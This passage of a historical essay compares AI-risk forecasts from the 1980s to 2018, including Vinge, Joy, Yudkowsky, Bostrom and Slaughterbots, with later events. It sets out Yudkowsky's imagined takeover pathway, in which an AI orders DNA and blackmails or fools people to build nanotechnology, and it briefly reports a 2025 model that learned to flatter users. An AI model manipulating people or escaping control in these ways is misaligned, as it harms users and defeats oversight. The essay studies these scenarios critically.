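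Missile defense software would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing in advance what either looked like, on a network that the enemy was destroying. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could repair it. Parnas accepted that such a system might work, but objected that nobody could ever have good reason to believe it would. He didn't expect AI research to help.

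The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that some of Parnas's colleagues on the panel thought he had given up too early. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. The official panel, the Eastport Study Group (1986), concluded that the software was feasible, though it wanted a looser design in which parts of the system could work independently. McCarthy was right about the theory, but a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and this specification depended on weapons and tactics that the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. The United States never built the system Reagan described, so neither side's prediction was tested.

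Parnas's essays are as topical as the Triple Revolution memorandum, but they have aged much better. Their subject came from Reagan's speech, but their argument rests on general facts about software and applies to any system that people must trust before they can test it properly.

### Japan's ten-year project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then chips. The new machines were meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once, and eventually to understand speech and translate between languages. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, began the ten-year project in 1982.

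*The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, presented this plan as an emergency for the United States, which had no plan of its own. The book argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, that machines able to reason with knowledge would multiply it, and that whoever built them first would lead the world economy. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted a national center for the technology. The harm they described would come from finishing second, and no machine in the book gets out of control.

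The news made Japan an easy choice. Japanese carmakers had taken so much of the American market that in 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports. Japanese companies also dominated video recorders and were overtaking American ones in memory chips. In June 1982 the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric trying to buy IBM's secrets. Even the NSA, whose main target was the Soviet Union, worried about Japan. The agency's history describes rumors that Japan was about to start making supercomputers, and a fear, based on what had happened to video recorders, that American suppliers might go out of business. The NSA opened a supercomputer research center partly in response.

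| Element | News by 1983 | Earlier appearance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country that falls behind in computing loses its wealth and independence | Trade disputes | Yes: Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber's *The American Challenge* (1967), in which Europe falls behind the United States | Partly right: computing created enormous wealth, much of it in the US |
| Japan is the country that gets ahead | Cars, video recorders, chips, the 1981 plan | Yes, in general form: Herman Kahn's *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970) | Wrong for AI, right for a while in memory chips |
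| Machines that reason from stored rules are the way to get there | New companies selling such programs | Yes: Feigenbaum's own research from 1965 | Wrong |
| The race is decided by the early 1990s | ICOT's ten-year schedule | None | Wrong |

There was some basis for choosing Japan. The same ministry had organized a successful chip project in the late 1970s, which was decent evidence that it could do so again. But Japan's record was in making known products better and cheaper, which is different from solving a research problem that nobody has solved. When the book came out, ICOT was about a year old and had a schedule but few results. Feigenbaum also had reasons to play up the threat. He had co-founded two companies that sold AI, and a national program would have helped the whole field. Readers can't tell from the text how much of the alarm was sincere.

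In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $600 million over five years on faster chips, AI software and three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA's managers had already wanted a big computing program, and Japan's computing plan helped them make the case for it to Congress. Britain used the same argument to justify its own program.

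Strategic Computing also connected the two fears. To keep ahead of Japan, an ally, DARPA proposed putting AI into the kind of military decisions that frightened CPSR, and CPSR campaigned against the plan. Finn and DuPont, historians of the group, say it began with fear of nuclear destruction. CPSR's closing notice, the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, says instead that the group began in 1981 to question Strategic Computing, which can't be right because the plan came out two years later.

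The Japanese project had cost about $400 million by the time it ended in 1992. ICOT had built working parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and an operating system and a programming language for them. It had also trained a generation of researchers. Its computers could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and Japanese manufacturers didn't want to sell them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to do the same work. The ministry gave the software away to anyone who asked.

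### Moravec's longer trend

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988, when fear of Japan was still strong, but his scenario does not depend on a rival country or a war. The book predicts that robots as intelligent as people will be common within 50 years and will then surpass and replace us. Moravec was cheerful about this and saw the machines as humanity's descendants.

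To get its dates, Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of about a billion simple calculations a second, and that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much, or ten trillion. He then plotted how much computing power a dollar had bought since about 1900, starting with mechanical calculators, and found that it had grown roughly a thousandfold every 20 years. If that growth continued, a $10 million supercomputer would do ten trillion calculations a second by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030.

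The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec had predicted. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do about 11 trillion arithmetic operations a second. He expected humanlike performance to come with the hardware, but no supercomputer of 2010 could hold a sensible conversation. When programs learned to do so in the 2020s, they relied on new learning methods and huge amounts of text from the internet as well as on fast chips. Moravec was right that tests of adult reasoning would be easier for machines than a one-year-old's skills of seeing and moving. Whether machines will replace humanity is still an open question.

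Moravec and the Triple Revolution committee both extrapolated trends, but the committee's covered a few years and Moravec's covered more than 80, including two world wars and a depression, so any one year's news could change his much less. Comparing him with Feigenbaum and McCorduck isn't entirely fair to them, because the price of computing is more predictable than which country will lead. Moravec's book is also famous partly because the trend held, and he couldn't have known in 1988 that it would.

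### What nobody had in the story

The AI market collapsed first. Companies had been buying expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists, along with special computers to run them. The rules proved expensive to maintain, and the programs failed badly on cases the rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market for the special computers collapsed, for reasons unrelated to Japan, and DARPA began cutting its AI spending. Some researchers had warned of an "AI winter" at the field's main American conference in 1984, the year after *The Fifth Generation* came out.

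Researchers were also returning to neural networks after long neglect. A 1986 paper popularized the training method that most later systems use. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese public broadcaster NHK, had published a network that was one of the closest ancestors of modern image recognition. It was not part of the Fifth Generation project, which was the focus of those who feared Japanese AI.

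Japan's stock market peaked in December 1989 and took 34 years to return to that level. The Soviet Union, the enemy in nearly every accidental-war story, broke up in 1991, the same year the World Wide Web opened to the public. *WarGames* had come closest to anticipating the Web, with a boy dialing computers from his bedroom, but the danger in the film came from one teenager and one military machine, not a network that everybody uses.

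The period's AI risk scenarios understandably omitted two other events, which were secret at the time. In September 1983, three months after Reagan watched *WarGames*, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm. The Soviet Union was also developing Perimeter, the closest anyone is known to have come to building the computer in *WarGames*. It could send launch orders semi-automatically if nuclear bombs were exploding and the leadership had gone silent, though a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act, according to the National Security Archive.

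The fear of Japanese AI largely disappeared with ICOT, which was reasonable, since people had learned that the project didn't work. But the argument for hurrying because a rival might succeed first didn't depend on Japan, and it returned decades later with China as the rival.

People lost interest in accidental war for a weaker reason. Finn and DuPont date CPSR's troubles, including problems with money and leadership, to the 1989 thaw in the Cold War. Friendlier relations made a deliberate attack less likely and a false alarm easier to disbelieve, but they didn't repair the warning systems or remove the missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the false alarm led President Yeltsin's aides to bring him the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike.

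## 1993 to 2008: the internet boom, nanotechnology and terrorism

By 1993 the Soviet Union had broken up and Japan's computer project was over, so people who wrote about dangerous AI had lost the two rival countries they usually put in their scenarios. In the best-known scenarios of the next 15 years, the danger comes from the technology itself, lone killers or well-meaning programmers, rather than from an enemy country.

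### Vinge's four routes

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after. Like Good, he expected smarter minds to build still smarter ones. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity because he thought existing models of the world would no longer apply after it, and he listed four ways it could happen.

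| Route | News by March 1993 | Earlier appearance | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes "awake" and smarter than people | Steadily faster computers | Yes: Good in 1959 | Open: AI outdoes experts at some intellectual work, but not all of it |
| A large network and its users wake up as one mind | Growth of the internet | Yes: Arthur C. Clarke's 1960s story "Dial F for Frankenstein", about the telephone network | Open, with no sign of it |
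| People work so closely with computers that they count as superhuman | Better workstations | Yes: Licklider in 1960 | Open: computers help people a great deal, but nobody calls the users superhuman |
| Biology improves the human brain | The Human Genome Project, begun in 1990 | Yes: Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) | Open, with no sign of it |

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The first half was right, though only an enthusiast would have bet against it. The second half has four years to run, and it looks much more respectable now than it did for most of the time in between. (The "thirty years" in his abstract ran out in 2023, so he had given himself some slack.)

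The news had little influence on Vinge's dates. He based them on the long trend in computing power that Moravec had plotted in *Mind Children*. He also described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away, which gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own range. He had already written about the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, when few people outside universities and the military had used the internet.

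Recent experience probably distorted Vinge's ranking of the routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. He thought the internet was the fastest-moving of the projects that might do this, and that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that computer systems would collapse under their own complexity if the people who ran them didn't get help from Usenet's users.

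Vernor Vinge was right in 1993 that people underestimated the internet, two years before Netscape's stock market debut set off the boom. But the internet did not produce a group mind, and the most progress has been on the first route to superhuman intelligence on his list, computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent. His suggestion that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers had a similar outcome. Organizers tried this from 1998, and for some years a good player with a computer could beat the computer alone. Then the programs became so strong that the person added little.

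Vinge also argued that no government could stop the process, because advances in automation bring such great economic and military advantages that banning them only ensures that "someone else will get them first". Cade had made nearly the same argument in 1966 with the Cold War in mind, but Vinge was writing when there was no obvious rival to fear.

### Joy's essay, influence by influence

The Nasdaq, the stock index that included most of the big internet companies, peaked on Friday, March 10, 2000. The following Monday, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which sold many of the computers that ran the internet. Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet" in a news report that day. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could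 make people an endangered species. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

Joy names his influences and dates most of them, so tracing them takes unusually little guesswork. His unease began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described people handing over more and more decisions until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". It also described an alternative in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Readers had to turn the page to discover that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. His bombs had killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's.

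Kaczynski had pressured newspapers into printing his manifesto in 1995, so the passage reached Joy through the news. The argument in it was much older, since Butler had described in 1863 how people slowly come to depend on machines. The case influenced Joy's choice of villain more than his argument. He wrote that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. But the murderous biologist came from Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, a novel Joy had read almost 20 years before.

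Genetically modified food was a big story in 1999, and Joy cites a newspaper column on it from that November. He also mentions the surprise of the first cloned mammal. But crops and cloning hardly figure in the threats he describes. His main concern with genetic engineering is that someone might release an engineered plague, by accident, in war or as terrorism.

For nanotechnology he relied on Eric Drexler, an engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes "assemblers". These molecular machines would place atoms and molecules one at a time, so they could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler warned that such artificial bacteria might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a danger that became known as gray goo.

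Joy had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and had spoken publicly about the ethics of nanotechnology in 1989. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 another physicist told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy called this "new news" and said it "radically changed" his opinion. He went back to the book and concluded that assemblers would quite likely arrive within 20 years.

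Joy let the news about molecular circuits settle his view of both future computers and assemblers, which is the clearest case of recency anchoring in the essay. The news was good evidence about future computers but weak evidence about assemblers, because a molecular circuit is just a smaller circuit and does not build anything, let alone copy itself.

The surge in government funding for nanotechnology is a less likely influence on Joy's essay. President Clinton proposed spending nearly $500 million on nanotechnology in January 2000, while Joy was presumably finishing the essay, but Joy doesn't mention the plan. He can't have got the idea of self-replicating machines from it, because Drexler had described them in print 14 years earlier. If anything, the funding drew attention away from them. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler complains that others took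 over the word "nanotechnology" to fund research into new materials and similar inert products. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had campaigned for the funding, argued that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms.

The essay reflects the technology boom. Joy describes an age of "triumphant commercialism" that was producing the most lucrative inventions ever seen. He concluded that the new technologies would be much harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, because companies would develop them for profit, while governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret laboratories. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002, but companies still went on to build the leading AI systems of the 2020s, as Joy's argument suggested.

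The essay's central argument seems to be Joy's own combination of older ideas. He argued that a bomb explodes only once, but something that copies itself can start small and spread everywhere. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas making a plague or a nanomachine might require only knowledge, which people can copy freely. Joy drew on 25 years of work with computer networks, where he had seen runaway copying cause a nuisance, and on his experience that software rarely works as its designers expect.

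Joy's forecasts held up less well than his reasoning. Twenty years later, there were still no assemblers. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative by 2010, but it never became an industry. He also predicted that by 2030 factories would turn out machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. AI chips had passed that mark on simple, low-precision arithmetic by the mid-2020s, but with ordinary silicon. It is still an open question whether intelligent robots will be possible by 2030, as he thought.

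Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled that in the 1950s some futurists expected a miniature nuclear plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, but neither happened. Their example is a fair warning against extrapolating from a laboratory result to a whole society. It applies well to Joy's treatment of assemblers, but less well to his worry about engineered diseases, because diseases already copy themselves.

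### From email to nanotechnology in a week

Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in a scholarly collection on global catastrophes in 2008, but a nearly complete draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated August 31, 2006. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit named after Vinge's idea. He argued that people would probably destroy themselves with AI by mistake, because they would build something powerful while wrongly believing they knew what it would do.

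One objection was that even a very clever program can act only as fast as the people and machines that carry out its orders. Yudkowsky answered by describing "one imaginable fast pathway" to better machines.

1. The AI solves protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. The AI must therefore work backward from a job to a shape, then to a chain, then to the DNA that codes for it.
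2. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such things to order and ship them. Some boasted of doing it in 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. The crude machine builds a better one, which builds a better one, until the AI has Drexler's nanotechnology and no longer needs people.

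He guessed that all this might take a week, assuming a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one and would experience the week as more than 19,000 years. He also admitted that this was only the sequence he had thought of, and that a smarter mind would presumably find a better one. Elsewhere in the chapter he warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often judge detailed stories more likely.

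Almost every part of Yudkowsky's scenario was already in print. Drexler's account quotes a 1981 paper that proposed designing proteins as the first step toward building with atomic precision. In Vinge's paper, a captive mind that thinks a million times faster than its jailers talks its way out by giving "helpful advice". In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial, a computer gets scientists to make a living creature for it. Ordering DNA by mail was newer. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from DNA they bought that way. Yudkowsky may well have had such news stories in mind, and if so, they were good evidence that the service existed.

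In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a standard test about as accurately as laboratory measurements. This was real but partial progress on the first step. AlphaFold relied on comparisons with related proteins from other species, and it started from a known chain, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has to invent the chain. Other AI programs could design simple working proteins by the mid-2020s. The second step was already possible when he wrote it, and the third is clearly possible, because people fall for frauds every day. Nobody has achieved the fourth or fifth.

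Yudkowsky was describing what a superintelligence could do, and none has tried, so the whole chain can't fairly be called wrong. But he got the order of events wrong. An AI far below human level in most respects made the breakthrough in protein folding, and biologists used it as an ordinary tool for years afterward. The scenario also omits any defense. In 2009 leading DNA suppliers formed a group to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although screening for known diseases might miss an entirely new protein.

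People still dispute whether the last two steps are possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that tiny self-copying factories already exist. Algae run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day, and the ribosomes inside them build proteins from coded instructions. This proves that such machines can exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly anyone could design a new kind. Speed matters most, because people would have time to notice a chain of steps that took 30 years. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a skeptical investigation, follows the scientists who hoped for revolutionary nanotechnology and then had to work out how to build it.

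### September 2001 and the anthrax letters

The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, and anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators in the following weeks killed five more. These three texts show no change around that date, though they should if the biggest news of the period shaped AI risk scenarios.

Vinge never mentions terrorism, although a truck bomb had exploded under the World Trade Center a month before his talk. Joy discusses it repeatedly, but he was writing 18 months before the September 11 attacks. Yudkowsky, the only one of the three who wrote after the attacks, lists them with Chernobyl and thalidomide to explain why people in 2006 were quicker to ask about safety than the founders of AI had been in 1955. His threat model includes no terrorists. A respectable laboratory mails the vials in his scenario, and he cites no anthrax case when he describes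 them, though they might remind a reader of the anthrax letters.

This null result comes from three texts, chosen partly because they are famous, and doesn't show that the attacks had no effect on writing about catastrophe. The collection that includes Yudkowsky's chapter also has one on nuclear terrorism. The attacks probably changed what people wrote about bombs and diseases without changing the views of those who worried about AI.

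The anthrax case only partly fits Joy's warning. The FBI concluded that one man had sent the letters, which matches Joy's fear of "extreme individuals". But the man the FBI named was a scientist at an Army laboratory with the right equipment, and Joy had expected knowledge alone to be enough.

### Networks trained on human writing

All three authors missed how people would build powerful AI. From about 2018, companies trained very large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of human writing, much of it from the internet. In the process, the networks learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Vinge had thought Usenet might wake up as a mind, but it turned out to be more useful as text for AI to learn from.

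Most of the evidence at the time favored approaches other than neural networks. Networks with many layers were hard to train because the correcting signal faded as it passed back through them. Other learning methods often did as well on standard tests with less trouble. In the most famous AI success of the period, an IBM computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using fast search and rules that its programmers had tuned by hand. Yudkowsky said the early hope that a trained network would simply turn out to be intelligent resembled alchemy.

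Still, some earlier work had hinted at language models. In 1965, Good predicted large networks that would handle language well. IBM researchers used statistics to translate between languages in the early 1990s, and in 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that learned to predict the next word. A well-read forecaster in 2006 could have listed this method but had little reason to put it first.

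Yudkowsky deserves partial credit for describing something like it as a way for things to go wrong. He wrote that researchers might accumulate working methods with "no deep understanding of how the combined system works" and still expect the result to be friendly. He noted that nobody could see how a neural network reached its decisions, and said it would be a nightmare scenario if nobody could make the powerful methods safe.

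He was further off about equipment. He thought the raw materials for AI were already in every wristwatch and dishwasher and only the knowledge was missing, whereas a bomb-maker needs large, visible plants. The leading AI of the 2020s came from data centers that cost billions of dollars and are easy to see. Vinge, who cared more about hardware, was closer. He even imagined the researchers saying "We were just tweaking some parameters...." as their excuse when it happened.

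An early dispute bears on whether this miss weakens the argument that AI is dangerous. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into smarter machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might score a tiny picture of a smiley face just as highly. Nobody would correct this during training, because the machine couldn't yet make such pictures in quantity, but once it was powerful enough it might fill the galaxy with them.

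Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face, a difference even simple networks could learn. Yudkowsky answered that a machine could tell the two apart without caring about the difference. It might know what its makers had meant and still pursue what it had learned to value.

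Hibbard's proposal has held up surprisingly well as engineering. Companies now commonly train one model to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train a chatbot. Because they learned from human writing, chatbots also understand what people mean far better than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. A critic can reasonably say that Yudkowsky pictured a mind picked almost at random from a vast space of possible minds, and that a network trained on human language is different and probably less alien. Chatbots also improved over several years in public view, whereas Yudkowsky had thought a sudden jump in ability more likely.

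The distinction between knowing and caring, however, doesn't depend on the machine's design. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had begun to flatter users absurdly, and traced the problem partly to training on their thumbs-up ratings. The model could presumably have told flattery from good advice if someone had asked, but it had learned to produce what earned approval. This is a small-scale version of the smiley problem, though OpenAI noticed within days and fixed it, which Yudkowsky's superintelligence would have prevented.

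Competition between developers, the speed of electronic thought and the difficulty of checking a system's goals also apply to AI of any design. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) connects the risk to how capable and general future systems become, and neither quality is specific to one method. However, the failed prediction weakens claims about how alien the goals would be, how suddenly the danger would come and how small a group could cause it.

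The shift to trained neural networks did the most harm to Yudkowsky's proposed solution. He hoped that an AI might prove mathematically, each time it rewrote its own code, that its goals would stay the same, much as engineers prove that a chip's design is correct. Such a proof requires goals that can be written down precisely, and nobody knows how to find them among the billions of learned numbers in a trained network.

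## 2010 to 2019: market crashes, drones and election interference

Yudkowsky's fear of a machine that understands people but doesn't share their goals reached a much wider audience through the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that human extinction would be a plausible default outcome if machines ever became far more intelligent than people. Most of the decade's other well-known scenarios were about people using AI as a weapon, and they drew much more on the news.

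### The flash crash in *Superintelligence*

The first chapter retells a recent disaster. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell a large number of stock-market futures, at a speed that depended on how easily the market seemed to be absorbing them. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, which the selling program used as a sign of demand, so it sold even faster. Prices collapsed. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. At the worst point, the market had lost a trillion dollars in value. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

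Bostrom drew three lessons from the crash. Simple programs can interact in ways nobody expects, a program will keep following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, and some safeguards have to be automatic because people are too slow. Wiener had made the second point in 1960, using a war game as his example. But Bostrom called the story "a digression", because the programs weren't very intelligent and posed a different kind of threat from the one in his book.

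The book uses the crash only as an illustration. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the argument on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, lists general premises, including that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources, and that a superintelligence could take control of those resources, including people. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good's 1965 paper, and Bostrom says in the preface that the argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader with helping to cause the crash by placing huge orders he meant to cancel. The charge made the book's account of the crash look incomplete but didn't affect its argument.

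The book's picture of how superintelligence would arrive has aged less well. Bostrom gave about as many pages to whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program, as to AI. He expected AI to come first but thought emulation had some chance of arriving sooner, because it seemed to need better equipment rather than new theories. Europe and the United States had both announced large brain research programs in 2013, but the idea can't have come from that news, because Moravec had described it in 1988. In 2024 researchers published a full wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

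Bostrom also gave a lot of weight to the possibility that one project, perhaps a secret one, would get so far ahead that it could dominate the world. His standard comparison was the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Several companies have instead developed the leading AI systems in close competition while selling access to the public, though that doesn't settle whether one of them could pull far ahead.

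Bostrom was cautious about timing. Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year, so he thought they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016. Experts in the surveys he reported gave a median 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought they put too little weight on later dates, because he had in mind six decades of AI predictions that had come too early. Relying on that history is nearly the opposite of following the news, and it seems to have pushed his estimates in the wrong direction too.

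### *Slaughterbots* and the drones of the time

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians from one party and student activists. At the end Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, says the film shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" (quoted by Common Dreams, 2017).

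The film was openly made to persuade. Russell and the institute showed it in Geneva that month, at an event held by campaigners for a ban on such weapons. Russell told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017) that he had written a one-page outline, that little of it survived, and that the production company came up with the executive's sales talk.

From July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that weapons able to choose their own targets were feasible "within years, not decades". They expected such weapons to become cheap and common because they would need no rare materials, and thought they would be ideal for assassinations. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria.

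In 2015 the drones in the headlines were mostly large, remotely piloted American aircraft that fired missiles in Pakistan and Yemen. The letter specifically excluded those. By the time of the film, small drones were in the news too. Islamic State fighters had dropped grenades from hobby drones in Mosul, and the Pentagon had demonstrated a swarm of 103 tiny aircraft. These events may have influenced the look of the film, but the idea was already in the letter. It was also in Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), in which small machines hunt soldiers on their own, and in Bostrom's takeover scenario, which mentions "target-seeking mosquito-like robots".

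Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used small explosive drones in enormous numbers, many costing a few hundred dollars each. The campaigners were right that such weapons would be small, cheap and deadly, but people still steer most of them by video. Some drones can finish an attack alone if jamming cuts the connection, and by 2025 Ukrainian units had software that let a handful of drones coordinate. These drones are still much less independent than the swarms in the film.

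The film was further off about who would use small armed drones and against whom. The main users are armies in open war rather than anonymous murderers. Attackers did send explosive drones at Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021, but both men survived, and nothing suggests that the drones recognized faces. The film also shows almost no defense against drones, whereas soldiers in Ukraine use jamming, nets and shotguns. Some critics called the scenario unrealistic at the time, Jones (2021) recalled in *Special Newsletter* when the institute released a sequel. So far they have been right about the massacres but wrong about how useful small armed drones would be.

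On November 21, 2026, nine years after the screening, governments meeting in the same city agreed to develop rules within two years. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. No ban has been in force, so the campaign can't take credit for preventing the massacres shown in the film.

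### A five-year horizon

*Slaughterbots* gives no date for its scenario, so it is hard to show that it was wrong. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) covers only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. Its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, and it built on a workshop held in February 2017. The lead author, Miles Brundage, had reviewed Bostrom's book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The 2018 report instead deals with deliberate harm by people, and leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers.

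Their central argument is that AI would reduce the work an attack takes. A criminal who wants to trick people by email can send millions of crude messages or spend hours researching one victim and writing something convincing. Software that did the research and writing would let the criminal send millions of convincing messages. More people could then carry out such attacks, and they could target victims who weren't previously worth the effort.

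Four short stories illustrate the dangers:

- Jackie manages a security robot and likes model trains. An AI system works this out from her online profile and shows her an advertisement for a train sale. The brochure she requests contains a program that steals her password.
- Criminals in eastern Europe use AI to find new software flaws and release WannaLaugh, a program that locks people's phones and laptops. Tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each in bitcoin. The rescue program that finally stops it wrecks millions more devices.
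- A cleaning robot joins the others in a German ministry, sweeps floors until it sees the finance minister, and explodes.
- Avinash, angry about corruption, writes long posts and orders smoke bombs for a protest. A police officer arrives at his office because a prediction system has flagged him.

The report also lists 19 kinds of attack. The table combines some of them and compares each with events before February 2018, though most of these links are inferences. "Late" means a kind of attack had not really arrived by February 2023 but has since, and "wrong so far" means it still hasn't.

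| Scenario | Related news | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | | | |
| Tailored phishing, then fake people on video calls | Russian messages to US Defense Department staff on Twitter | A few frauds with cloned voices | Late |
| AI finds new software flaws | A 2016 Pentagon hacking contest for machines | Mostly research | Late |
| Hacking software adapts to its target | Attacks on Ukraine's power grid | No known case | Late |
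| Ransomware epidemic on phones and home devices | WannaCry, May 2017 | No | Wrong so far |
| AI picks victims, sets ransoms and handles criminals' chores | Professional ransomware gangs | Little sign | Late |
| Humanlike bots overwhelm a website | The Mirai attack, October 2016 | Yes, with simpler bots | Partly right |
| Attackers poison or copy AI models | Laboratory demonstrations | Mostly in laboratories | Partly right |
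| **Physical** | | | |
| Hobby drones carry explosives | Islamic State drones | Yes | Right, but already happening in 2018 |
| A cleaning robot or driverless car delivers a bomb | Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot-carried bomb in 2016 | No | Wrong so far |
| Swarms, self-aiming weapons and attackers far away | The Pentagon's swarm test | Early military use | Partly right |
| **Political** | | | |
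| Surveillance picks out dissidents | China's plans for a "social credit" score | Yes | Right, but already happening in 2018 |
| Realistic fake videos of leaders | "Fake news" in 2016, deepfakes in 2017 | Crude ones | Late |
| AI targets voters and influential people with tailored lies | Interference in the 2016 US election | Little sign | Partly right: the tools exist, but their effect is disputed |
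| Floods of junk drown out real information | Political bots in 2016 | Just beginning | Late |
| Platforms steer what people see | Facebook's experiment on users' emotions, reported in 2014 | Yes | Right, but already happening in 2018 |

When its five years were up, the report would probably have seemed alarmist. The predictions in the table that clearly came true all described things already under way when it was written. In the month it was published, for example, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang, much like the one that caught Avinash, that combined data from cameras, phones and other sources to flag people for detention.

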